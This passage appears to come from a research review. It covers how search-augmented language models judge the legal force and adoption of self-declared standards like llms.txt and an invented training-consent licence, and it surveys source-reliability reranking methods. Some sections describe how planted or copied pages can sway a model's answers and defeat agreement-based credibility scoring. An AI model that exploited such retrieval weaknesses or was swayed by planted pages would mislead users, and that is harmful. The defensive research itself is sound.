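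These results also may not apply to current chatbots. The models tested had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the models may not have seen the relevant part. The effect also varied with the material. The same changes altered 32% of the largest model's verdicts on a set of contract questions, compared with 8% in the main test.

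This is worrying for self-declared standards. Suppose an AI company trains on artists' work without permission, and a user asks whether it has broken the Open Training Consent Licence. A model might say the company is "non-compliant" because its behaviour sounds wrong, without considering whether the licence applies to it. Asking the model to quote the relevant clause first might not help. When Sadhu and colleagues tried this on the cases that had seemed least sensitive to the rule, no model improved significantly and one became less accurate.

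### A proposal for a direct test

A test that nobody has run would measure overstatement of legal force more directly than the studies above. Researchers would ask a model whether a particular party has to follow instruments whose legal status lawyers have already established. Each question would name the party, the place and the date, because a document can bind one company and not another.

The questions should come in pairs that look alike, one involving a binding instrument and the other a non-binding one. For example, the principles of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework are enforceable against a company that has certified itself, but not against one that never joined. The Artistic License sets conditions for someone who copies the licensed code, but not for someone who writes a similar program from scratch. A model could not score well by assuming that all voluntary schemes are unenforceable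 or that all licences are binding.

The model would answer each question three times, in separate conversations:

1. with only the instrument's own page
2. with an independent page added, such as a news article or a law firm's note
3. with an official statement added, such as a statute, a court decision or a regulator's notice

The researchers would then calculate two error rates for each condition:

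overstatement = non-binding instruments the model calls binding / all non-binding instruments

understatement = binding instruments the model calls non-binding / all binding instruments

Answers such as "I can't tell from this page" should be counted separately. They are often sensible when the model has seen only the instrument's own page, but not when an official statement settles the matter.

Suppose that two models each answer questions about 20 binding and 20 non-binding instruments, with these made-up results:

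| Pages shown | Model A overstates | Model A understates | Model B overstates | Model B understates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own page only | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Independent page added | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Official statement added | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

When the search results contain only the instrument's own page, each model makes 12 errors in 40 answers. Both have an error rate of 30%, but Model A tends to overstate legal force and Model B tends to understate it. Model A almost stops overstating once the results include an official statement, so better search results would fix most of its errors. Model B still treats 8 of the 20 binding instruments as non-binding, so its errors come mainly from the model rather than the search results.

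A real test would need many more instruments. With only 20 of each kind, an observed overstatement rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 61%. With 200 of each kind, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%.

Official statements about non-binding instruments would be hard to find, because regulators rarely comment on them. The researchers could add invented instruments on stored pages, as in the SearchGEO test. They could then reverse the official statement, much as Sadhu and colleagues reversed their rules, and see whether the model's answer changes. They should also ask some questions without any pages, to learn what the model already knows about the real instruments.

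The wording of the questions also matters. In Alrajeh's test, models accepted 19% of false premises about which article covered a subject. The researchers should therefore ask both "Do we have to follow this licence?" and "What records does this licence require us to keep?", since a manager who already believes the licence is binding would probably ask the second.

Finally, graders would need to separate legal duties from practical pressure, such as the pressure on suppliers to follow the Japanese purchasing guideline that Schwab and colleagues examined. If a supplier asks about the guideline, the answer "you must follow this to win the contract" is correct. An answer overstates the guideline's legal force only if it presents it as a legal requirement for every AI company.

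## Whether models overstate adoption

Researchers can check what models say about legal force against statutes and court rulings, but no equivalent record exists for adoption. Someone has to count the users, and the result depends on whose use they count and what they accept as use. Published counts for llms.txt, a proposed web format, range from under 0.005% of websites to 28%.

### A file for AI models

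Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research groups Answer.AI and fast.ai, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024) describes how a website's owner puts a short text file at a predictable address, such as example.com/llms.txt. The file gives the site's name, usually a summary, and links to the pages an AI agent is most likely to need, so the agent doesn't have to work through menus, adverts and code meant for human visitors.

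The name llms.txt resembles robots.txt, an older file in which site owners tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) what they may access. But llms.txt neither permits nor blocks anything. The specification.website guide for web developers, */llms.txt*, calls the file a convention and "not a ratified standard", and adds that no AI company discloses whether its crawlers read it.

Google's teams give different advice about llms.txt. Google's guide for website owners states that Google Search, including its AI features, doesn't use the file. But Chrome for Developers' *llms.txt* explains how Lighthouse, Google's tool for checking websites, looks for the file, and warns that agents may take longer to understand a site without one. The check is optional, and a site without the file doesn't fail it. In *Google's Mueller Says llms.txt Can't Help LLMs Differentiate Sites*, Southern (2026) reports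 that John Mueller of Google sees a narrow role for the file once an agent is already on a site. Search Engine Journal's *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents* reports that the two teams' guidance still differed after Howard revised the format in August 2026.

PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tell site owners to manage crawlers with robots.txt and mention llms.txt only in their developer documentation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation. A model could therefore truthfully say that all three companies "use llms.txt", but many users would take this to mean that the companies' chatbots read other sites' llms.txt files, which none of them has promised.

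### Counting the files

Originality.ai, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, found 36,120 llms.txt files among more than 3 million websites (about 1.2%) in May 2026, according to PPC Land. A year earlier it had found 4,088. "Adoption grew almost ninefold in a year" and "about 99% of sites don't have one" both describe this count fairly, but they would leave a user with opposite impressions.

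Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found the file on 28% of 137,210 domains in the same month. Linehan works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, and the domains belonged to users of its web analytics. These users know more about technology and search rankings than most site owners, so she treats 28% as an upper bound.

The figure of under 0.005% of all websites comes from Sistrix, another seller of search tools. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) quotes it without giving a date or sample. The figure cannot be right for 2026, because Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, collected 584,107 non-empty files that July, nearly all of them llms.txt files. If those made up less than 0.005% of websites, there would be more than 11 billion websites, several times the usual estimates.

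Two counts from November 2026 used narrower groups of sites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites on Tranco, a public ranking. In *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026), APIs.io checked the websites of the companies in its directory, which lists companies that let other software connect to theirs. The table lists the counts in order.

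| Who counted | When | Which sites | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistrix, quoted by Common Crawl | No date given | "All websites" | Under 0.005% |
| Originality.ai, reported by PPC Land | May 2026 | More than 3 million websites | About 1.2% |
| Web Almanac, quoted by Common Crawl | 2025 | No sample given | About 2% |
| ProGEO.ai, reported by PPC Land | March 2026 | The Fortune 500, the largest US companies | 7.4% |
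| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | The 10,000 most popular websites | 11.3% |
| Common Crawl | July 2026 | About 4.9 million sites its crawler can reach | 11.7% |
| Linehan | May 2026 | 137,210 domains using Ahrefs analytics | 28% |
| APIs.io | November 2026 | 26,886 websites of software providers | 28.2% |

Which of these adoption rates is relevant depends on the reader. The last row is the most useful to a software company deciding whether to publish a file for coding agents, but it is of little use to a restaurant owner. For comparison, 92.8% of the Fortune 500 had a robots.txt file.

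The result also depends on what counts as a file. Common Crawl's data can support at least four answers from a single sample:

- About 22% of the addresses returned something when the crawler asked for llms.txt.
- About 12% returned plain text. Most of the others sent an ordinary web page, or their robots.txt file by mistake.
- About 6% returned a file with the title, summary and lists of links that Howard's format describes.
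- About 4% returned a file that did not come from a recognisable template.

The last two figures are rough, because they apply percentages from the whole collection of files to this sample. They matter because the word "adoption" implies a decision. The website builder Wix generates an llms.txt file for every site it hosts, and Wix files made up 41% of the collection. Many owners of those sites may not know they have one. Another 2.5% of the files advertised a web address for sale.

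### Publishing, reading and obeying

llms.txt works only if site owners publish the file and AI systems read it, so a count of published files measures adoption only by site owners.

Linehan also examined requests for the files. Of the roughly 38,000 domains with a file, 97% received no request for it in May 2026 from anyone, human or bot. The share of all the sampled domains with a file that someone requested was therefore

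28% × 3% ≈ 0.8%.

Even this overstates use by AI. The remaining files received about 22,000 requests, and Linehan could trace 19.5% of them to AI tools. Programs that check websites for search marketers made 21.7% of the requests, and nearly half of those came from Ahrefs itself. Lighthouse, which had given marketers a new reason to discuss the file, made 22 requests.

The requests most relevant to chatbots came from bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Linehan divides these bots into two groups, which made 559 and 233 requests. Even if every request had gone to a different domain, the bots would have reached fewer than 0.6% of the domains in the sample.

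The data cover one month, before Howard's August revision gave site owners a standard way to point agents to the file. Some AI tools may be among the unidentified bots, which made 14.9% of the requests. The count also leaves out files in subfolders that cover only a site's documentation. But a bot can also download a file and ignore it. Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* reports a similar result from website plugin data. Even the bot most likely to request the file did so on only a small fraction of the sites it crawled. Complete SEO sells search services too, but this finding doesn't give customers a reason to buy an llms.txt file.

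Coding agents are the main exception. Anthropic's Claude Code requested llms.txt more often than any AI search or assistant bot did. Howard writes of llms.txt files in *Changes* (2026), a page about the revised format, that coding agents "use them reliably". This may be true of software documentation, where he says the files are most common, but Linehan did not analyse documentation separately. Her data contradict Mueller's June 2025 remark that "no AI system currently uses llms.txt", if it is taken literally. Web pages still quote the remark, and a model that repeated it today would understate adoption.

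The llms.txt format has no commands for agents to obey. The nearest equivalent is following a file's links, and Linehan leaves open whether agents do so. Some site owners still try to set rules in the file, and Common Crawl found copyright notices, limits on crawling or other policy language in 6.6% of the files. The format has no opt-out function, so an opt-out written there has no effect. One site's llms.txt listed Common Crawl's bot as blocked while its robots.txt allowed it.

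Artists would publish the invented Open Training Consent Licence by putting it on their pictures. AI companies would read it if their crawlers detected it, and obey it by asking before they train. A million artists could apply the licence without any AI company looking for it. "Widely adopted" would then describe only the artists, but the user asked whether companies have to obey.

### An opt-out with committed readers

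By contrast, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that they would support a newer proposal, a simple robots.txt entry that asks every crawler not to use a site for AI training. *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to add support in the following months and Google in 2027. Meta liked the idea but had not committed to it.

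Despite that headline, the proposal is an "individual draft" with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains the robots.txt standard, according to Cooper (2026) in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. Cooper adds that support from the four largest search and AI providers could still make it the usual way to opt out, whatever the IETF decides.

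AI companies have committed to reading the opt-out before many sites have had a chance to publish it, whereas many sites publish llms.txt but few companies are confirmed to read it. A model that judged the opt-out by its official recognition would understate its likely importance. A model that relied on the headlines could call it a standard, or tell a publisher that it will stop AI training. Publishers would still depend on the companies to honour it, as Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

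### Mentions, copies and silent departures

A model with web search rarely has server logs, so it mostly has to judge adoption of llms.txt from web pages. Marketers, developers and journalists have written about the format at length, which is some evidence of interest but much weaker evidence of use.

The number of independent observations matters more than the number of pages. Suppose that a page calling a format "widely adopted" is r times as likely to appear if the statement is true as if it is false. If k such pages rest on separate observations, then

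odds after reading = odds before reading × r^k.

With r = 2, ten independent pages would multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine of the ten copied the first, the odds would only double. In the earlier tests of planted pages, apparent agreement between sources swayed models' answers, which suggests that models could easily treat copied pages as independent evidence.

Honest pages can cause this problem too, not just promotional ones. The finding that 97% of files went unrequested appears in Linehan's article, Originality.ai's June update, PPC Land's report on that update and Common Crawl's analysis. All four credit Ahrefs, which made the measurement once, but a model that counted pages would count four sources.

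Promotional pages add a bias in a format's favour. Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools, warned in documentation quoted by Search Engine Journal that a site without a clear llms.txt file "risks being misrepresented by AI systems". When Google added its Lighthouse check, Semrush told marketers that a Google-backed audit of readiness for AI agents gave them "a reputable way to justify their work to stakeholders". Businesses that sell help with a format usually have more reason to write about it than site owners who tried it and saw no effect.

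Some pages also get the basic facts wrong. Search Engine Land wrongly described llms.txt as a way to allow or block AI companies' crawlers. A headline in The Decoder called it a "web standard". An earlier version of Gillham's *LLMs.txt Tracking Study and Live Dashboard*, published by Originality.ai, states that tools such as Claude and Perplexity support llms.txt or its longer variant directly, but also quotes Mueller's remark that no AI system uses it. If a search tool passed only one of these passages to a model, the user's answer would depend on which one it passed.

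Abandonment leaves even fewer traces, because companies sometimes announce that they have joined a scheme but rarely that they have left. Between 19 and 25 November 2026, the number of popular sites with an llms.txt file rose from 1,123 to 1,129. AnswerIndex's records for each site showed 28 additions and 22 losses. Nine of the 22 sites had removed the file, and the other 13 had become unreachable or refused the request. A model reading ordinary web pages would be unlikely to find evidence of any of these losses. If one of the two start-ups stopped following the invented licence, its name would probably stay on the group's website.

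Counts can also go out of date when their publisher corrects them. AnswerIndex first reported that 16.2% of sites blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Four days later it corrected the figure to 6.7%, because it had wrongly counted sites that denied access to their robots.txt file as blocking every bot. Pages that copied the first figure may still show it.

These problems make adoption harder to judge than legal force. A statute can settle whether a licence is legally binding, but no single document can show whether people use a standard. General knowledge helps less than it does with law, because the quality of a format doesn't reliably predict whether it will spread. Official recognition is also a poor guide. The IETF has published a specification for security.txt, a file for reporting security flaws, but APIs.io found three times as many sites with llms.txt.

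### What chatbots say about adoption

No published test appears to have examined what chatbots say about the adoption of llms.txt or similar proposals. The llms.txt case shows how a model could overstate adoption, but not how often models do.

The closest evidence comes from the same industry. In April 2026 the search consultant Lily Ray described how AI search systems repeat invented claims about search marketing, and PPC Land calls this a self-reinforcing cycle. Ray's *The AI Slop Loop* gives the example of articles that list "winners and losers" from changes to Google's rankings without naming a single website. If AI systems treat such articles as evidence, they could do the same with articles claiming that "everyone" is adopting llms.txt. But Ray's examples are invented events, whereas llms.txt is real and many accurate pages describe it. A current model that ran several searches might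 well find Linehan's figures and give a balanced answer.

To test this, researchers would need to ask about publishing and reading separately. The claim that many websites publish llms.txt is defensible, but the request data don't support the claim that AI search engines widely use it. A grader who marked both as claims about "adoption" would miss the error. The grader would also need to accept a range of figures, provided the model named the sample and the month. An answer of "28%" with no mention of Ahrefs's customers would quote the figure accurately but overstate how common the file is on the web as a whole.

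## Ranking and filtering sources by authority before the model answers

Many models can tell which of two sources is better but don't use that judgement when they answer. Prompting them to do so is unreliable, as the defensive prompt in the SearchGEO test showed. The search system could instead score each source's reliability before the model writes anything, then use the scores to drop pages, reorder them or reduce their influence on the answer.

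These methods do not change how the answering model is trained. Researchers have mostly tested them on factual questions, and nobody seems to have tried them on self-declared standards or licences.

### Keeping the most authoritative pages

The simplest method is to keep only the pages from the most authoritative sites. Yao and colleagues tested this on 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D effectively prevents heart disease and cancer. They collected ten web pages for each question, mixing sites with high and low PageRank. The five small models from their other tests scored each page's authority from its web address alone, then answered from the pages with the highest scores. For comparison, the models also chose pages by relevance to the question and by usefulness for answering it.

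The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models kept a single page.

| Model | No filter | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

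Choosing pages by authority helped every model and did best when the models kept three or five pages. Yao and colleagues write that all the filters improved performance, but in their figures, keeping the most relevant page made four of the five models less accurate. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that relevance sways models too easily.

The test favoured judging sources by authority, because the researchers chose topics that attract misinformation and deliberately included obscure sites. Large medical institutions also publish answers to questions about vitamin D, whereas regulators rarely comment on private licences.

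### Weighting pages by type of source

A less drastic method keeps all the candidate pages but changes their order. In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the formula

score = similarity × λ,

where similarity measures how close a page is in meaning to the question, and λ is a fixed weight for the type of source. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for governments down to 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

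They tried it with ten questions on a collection of 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. The share of the top five results that were on topic rose from 48% to 72%, but the share that were misleading fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The weights had also pushed down accurate documents from low-rated sources, which made room for misleading ones.

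Every misleading document in the main test had an honest label, such as "AI-generated". The method was worse at keeping such documents out when the researchers gave them the label of a better source. A group that calls itself a registry or an institute could benefit from the same weakness if the system guesses the type of source from its name.

### Legal rank

In law, some sources outrank others by rule, so a system can use those ranks to judge authority. *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese legal assistant that searches 220,000 statutory provisions, 100,000 court cases and the live web. It sorts statutes by their place in the legal hierarchy, with national laws above administrative regulations, and cases by their weight as references. Sources of equal rank stay in their original order. When ranks are available, the system also instructs the model to present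 and cite higher-ranking sources first.

The evaluation compared different ways of wording the query, with two people with legal backgrounds judging the results of 20 searches. It did not isolate the effect of this ordering. In a separate user study, participants without legal training rated their trust in the evidence at 4.5 out of 5, while those with legal training rated theirs at 3.8. An orderly list of sources may therefore be most reassuring to the people least able to spot a mistake about legal force.

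*Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about Chinese law and scores criminal cases by the rank of the court. A case from a high court gets an authority score of 1.1, one from an intermediate court gets 1.05, and one from a lower court gets 1.0.

Suppose we used these scores as multipliers, as in the health study. A high court case with a similarity of 0.74 and a lower court case with a similarity of 0.80 would score

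0.74 × 1.1 = 0.814 and 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80,

so the high court case would move ahead. But if the lower court case had a similarity of 0.82, it would keep its lead. The multiplier settles close contests and leaves clear ones alone.

Legal-R1 itself adds the two quantities:

score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × authority,

where α sets the balance between them. It then subtracts a penalty for cases whose sentences resemble those of cases it has already chosen. Before that penalty, with authority scores of 1.1 and 1.0, the high court case in the example wins if α is below 0.625. If the system first rescales authority to run from 0 to 1, the case wins whenever α is below about 0.94. The same court ranks can therefore matter a little or a lot, depending on a technical choice that users never see.

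Reranking raised Legal-R1's average score on two sets of Chinese legal questions from 59.6 to 60.3. It lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, Legal-R1's base model, from 55.9 to 54.7. The reranking step did several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of court rank. That effect may have been small, because about 93% of the 53,277 cases came from lower courts and had the same authority score.

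A hierarchy like this does not include private licences. LawCompass would find the Open Training Consent Licence only through its web search, and would label it as a web page in its list of sources. The label would usefully separate the licence from the statutes, but it would not show whether a court might enforce the terms.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Fixed weights require someone to decide how far to trust each source. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, developed a method that estimates this from how often sources agree:

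1. A model answers a set of test questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?", using one source at a time. If a source has nothing relevant, the answer is "I don't know".
2. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weight.
3. Each source gets a reliability w, the share of its answers that matched the winning ones. Answers of "I don't know" don't count.
4. Each source gets a new voting weight, v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote until the weights settle.

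When a user asks a question, the system consults the most reliable relevant sources, usually four, and picks the answer with the greatest total weight.

One example used six sources to answer when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no relevant information. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018, which was wrong. But the two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of only 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them a combined weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48. The source for 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89, which gave it a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote chose 2017.

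The method beat ordinary retrieval and simple majority voting in simulations with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, which are now old and weak models. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting only a few of them cut the text that the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tried to estimate the reliability of real people from news coverage. They estimated 0.175 for one politician, compared with 0.165 according to fact-checkers. For a social media account that posted breaking news, they estimated 0.66 against a true figure of 0.74, because there were fewer pages to check recent posts against. They acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult for the same reason. The method may therefore be less accurate for a licence published last spring, which is both recent and specialised.

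Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, dispense with the test questions. Their method converts the retrieved documents into points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and assumes that a hidden "true" document lies near most of them. If d₁₂ is the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, then the squared distance from document 1 to the true document is

e₁ = ½(d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃),

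and its credibility score is 1/e₁. The system either tells the model these scores or uses them to adjust how much attention it pays to each document. With Mistral 7B, telling the model the scores raised accuracy on one set of factual questions from 59.7% to 64.3%. The gains were not universal. On another set, the same approach lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6%.

### Reducing a page's influence

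Dropping pages with low credibility scores risks losing important information, so *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every page and changes how much each one influences the model's answer. A language model contains many components called attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the words before it. *CrAM* first finds the heads that matter most for spreading false claims by reducing one head's attention to a false document and measuring how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. In the heads with the largest effect, it then multiplies the attention to each document by that document's credibility score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

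They tested this by adding one false document to four passages from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, a much older model, supplied the credibility scores. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on one set of trivia questions.

| Model | Wikipedia only | False document added | Scores stated in the prompt | Low-scoring documents removed | Attention reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
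| Llama 2 13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

A single false document made the model's answers much worse, and reducing the model's attention to low-scoring documents reversed most of the effect. Removing those documents worked nearly as well and is much simpler. With perfect scores, reducing attention did better still, and it also outperformed a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on credibility labels. The quality of the scores therefore matters at least as much as the method of applying them. Reducing attention requires access to the model's internal workings, so only the company that runs a closed chatbot could add it.

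Giving the models the scores worked worst in that test, but Llama 3 8B, the newest of the three, gained nearly 13 points from it. A fuller description of each source may work better than a number. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues gathered 611 claims on which web pages disagreed and tested expert ratings of news sites at three stages. They removed unreliable sites, ranked reliable ones higher, or left the ranking unchanged and described each site to the model as it answered. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over true and false claims, when the models answered directly.

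| Model | No information about sources | Unreliable sites removed | Reliable sites ranked higher | Sites described to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| Mistral | 70.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

Ranking by credibility made both models worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible site may not have the most useful evidence, and that turning a description into a number loses information. Filtering out sites can also remove the misleading version of a claim, which a model may need to see to recognise it.

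These results seem to contradict the large gains from authority filtering on the 120 yes-or-no questions, but the two tests chose their sources differently. Yao and colleagues deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites, while Ge and colleagues used the sources Google ranked highest for each claim, so Google had already filtered them once. Chatbots that rely on a good search engine are probably closer to the second case, so they may gain less from further ranking.

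### When sources copy one another

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. For example, ten websites might discuss the invented licence. Six repeat its authors' press release, four are independent, and the two groups disagree on every test question. In the first vote of the method by Hwang and colleagues, the copies win by six to four. Each copy then has a reliability of 1 and a weight of 10 × 1 − 1 = 9, while each independent site has a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. The copies win the next vote by 54 to −4, so repeating the vote makes a narrow majority look like certainty.

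The similarity-based method has the same flaw. If two copies of the press release have a squared distance of 0.02 between them, and an independent article has a squared distance of 0.50 from each, the formula gives each copy an e of 0.01 and a credibility score of 100. The independent article gets an e of 0.49 and a score of about 2.

Adila and colleagues accept that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they cite a large analysis of search results to argue that this is rare. That may be true for ordinary questions, but probably not for questions about a new licence in a data void.

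A better response is to count all copies of a claim as one vote. If the system recognised the six copies and gave each a sixth of a vote, the independent sites would win by four votes to one. Copies are easy to recognise when the text is identical, but much harder when the claims are reworded, as in the SearchGEO test.

Fixed weights avoid part of this problem, because a blog's weight stays the same even when ten blogs repeat a claim. Those blogs could still take up most of the places in the results.

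### One score for a whole website

The licence's own website is the best source on what the licence requires, but a poor one on whether anyone has to follow it. All the methods above would normally give the site the same score for both questions. If the score is high, the model may believe the site's claim that the licence is a global standard. If it is low, the model may use a blogger's summary to answer a question about what the licence says.

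Even a well-known publisher can be more reliable on some subjects than on others. BSI deserves a high authority score on the contents of technical standards, but it overstated the legal effect of EN 18286.

Narrower sources would help a little. Hwang and colleagues note that a "source" can be anything from a news website to the statements of one politician. But this still divides information by who provided it, and the difficulty here is that one author is reliable about some things and not others. The weight would have to depend on the question as well:

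score = similarity × λ(source, type of question).

For illustration, the licence's website might get a weight of 0.95 for questions about its text and 0.30 for questions about its standing. A court's website might get a high weight for questions about legal force and a low one for questions about adoption. None of the studies above tried varying weights by question.

Such a system would first have to separate questions about a document's contents from questions about its standing, which users often combine. For example, a user who asks "What records do we have to keep under this licence?" is asking about the licence's contents and assuming something about its standing. The system would also need an exception for statements a source makes against its own interest, which deserve a high weight even on questions of standing.

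### Private licences that bind

A system that favours institutions could hide a document that has legal force but no official recognition. For example, a programmer might ask whether they can remove the authors' names from code under the Artistic License. A filter that kept only government and news sites might leave out the text of the licence, whose wording mattered in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

Ranking can exclude sources even when it is meant only to favour some over others. Pang and colleagues describe their court scores as a lightweight preference, so a case from a lower court can still appear if it is relevant enough. But a model usually receives only the first few results, so a page that slips from fifth to sixth place may never reach it. The method that reduces attention can also penalise a document more than its original score suggests. It rescales the scores from 0 to 1, so the least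 credible document always gets zero in the adjusted heads. Two documents with scores of 9 and 8 out of 10 would end up with 1 and 0.

Ranking by institution can also help a private licence. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* is a federal appeals court ruling, so a system that ranked sources by legal authority would put it above a forum post claiming that nobody can enforce a free licence. This helps only if the search covers rulings on licences in general as well as pages that name the licence in question.

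The safest design is probably to keep the document's own text in every case and apply the ranking only to pages about its standing. Results from Ge and colleagues partly support this, because the models did best when they still had the evidence and were also told who had published it.

### Five pages about the invented licence

Suppose a user asks whether AI companies have to obey the Open Training Consent Licence, and a search returns the five pages below. The similarities are made up, and the weights come from the health study.

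| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence's own website | 0.90 | 0.70 (organisation) | 0.63 |
| A blog's copy of the press release | 0.86 | 0.50 (blog) | 0.43 |
| A start-up that displays the seal | 0.80 | 0.35 (unknown) | 0.28 |
| A law firm's note on when private licences bind | 0.64 | 0.70 (organisation) | 0.45 |
| A copyright office's page on AI training | 0.60 | 0.90 (government) | 0.54 |

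Weighting by type of source helps most in cases like this, where the top three pages by similarity all come from the licence's authors and supporters. With the weights, the model instead receives the licence's website, the copyright office's page and the law firm's note, which together are enough for a good answer.

A filter that kept only the most authoritative page would keep the copyright office's. The model could then explain what the law requires of AI companies, but it couldn't tell an artist what the licence's terms are or warn a company that had accepted them.

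Voting by agreement would do worse. The copyright office and the law firm don't mention this licence, so an answer based on either of them would probably be "I don't know" and wouldn't count as a vote. Only the answers based on the three supporters would be counted. The similarity method would also favour these three, because their pages resemble one another.

But for a licence this new, the search might return only the first three pages. Weighting would put the licence's own website first and the blog second. Reducing attention would not help either, since the website would have the highest score of the three and keep its full influence. The system would need to run another search, without the licence's name, for the law on when a private licence binds a company that never agreed to it.

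## Training models to make calibrated claims about status

A model's training largely determines how firmly it repeats claims about the invented Open Training Consent Licence when a search finds only pages by the licence's supporters. Developers could train a model to use credibility labels, give less weight to copied pages, link facts to their sources, or state its confidence honestly. Nobody appears to have trained a model specifically on the standing of licences, standards or certificates, so the evidence comes from other kinds of question.

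### Fine-tuning on credibility labels

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labelled retrieved documents as high, medium or low in credibility and fine-tuned models to take the labels into account. The models date from 2023, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

The team made about 15,000 training examples from existing question sets. A search program scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and the researchers turned those scores into the three labels. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and it wrote an explanation that used the labels to reach that answer. The fine-tuned models learned to write similar explanations without being given the answer.

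The training labels therefore measured relevance and not trustworthiness. Pan and colleagues added dates and sources only when they tested the models, using the formula

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / limit⌋, 1), S),

where R is relevance from 1 (low) to 3 (high), T is the document's age when the user asks, and S is the reliability of its source, also from 1 to 3. A document loses one level of relevance each time its age passes another multiple of the limit. It gets a high label only if it is relevant, recent and from a reliable source.

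In one test, three quarters of the retrieved news articles were fake. With the labels visible, the ordinary Mistral 7B answered 31.5% of the questions correctly and the fine-tuned version answered 61.3%. So the training carried over from labels about relevance to labels about sources. But these labels were perfect, because the researchers had generated the fake articles themselves and marked them all as low. No developer would have such reliable labels for every new licence on the web.

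The formula would also work badly for questions about legal force. A copyright act doesn't mention the invented licence, so a search program would probably give it an R of 1. The act would then get a low label, no matter how reliable the legislature's website is. The licence's own website would get an R of 3 and, if its source reliability were 2, a medium label.

Adila and colleagues note that credibility labels are costly to make by hand and hard to produce at scale. As a possible solution, *TRACE* (2025) describes a small model trained to read a text and score its reliability from 0.1 to 1.0. No source appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model had to judge the text itself rather than memorise which websites were reliable. This is useful for unfamiliar websites, but a reliability score doesn't show whether a licence is binding, because a licence can be accurate, coherent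 and easy to check without binding anyone.

Labels may also do little good when a model is trained on the labelled text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on made-up documents that carried a warning that the contents were false. The warnings reduced belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy. "The global standard for AI training consent" is a plausible phrase, so a "low credibility" label might not stop a model from absorbing it.

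### Discounting repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn models' preference for a government source, then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to resist this effect.

Their method uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" stays fixed while the "student" learns. Both see two conflicting tables, and the student also sees a version in which one of the tables appears twice. Training minimises

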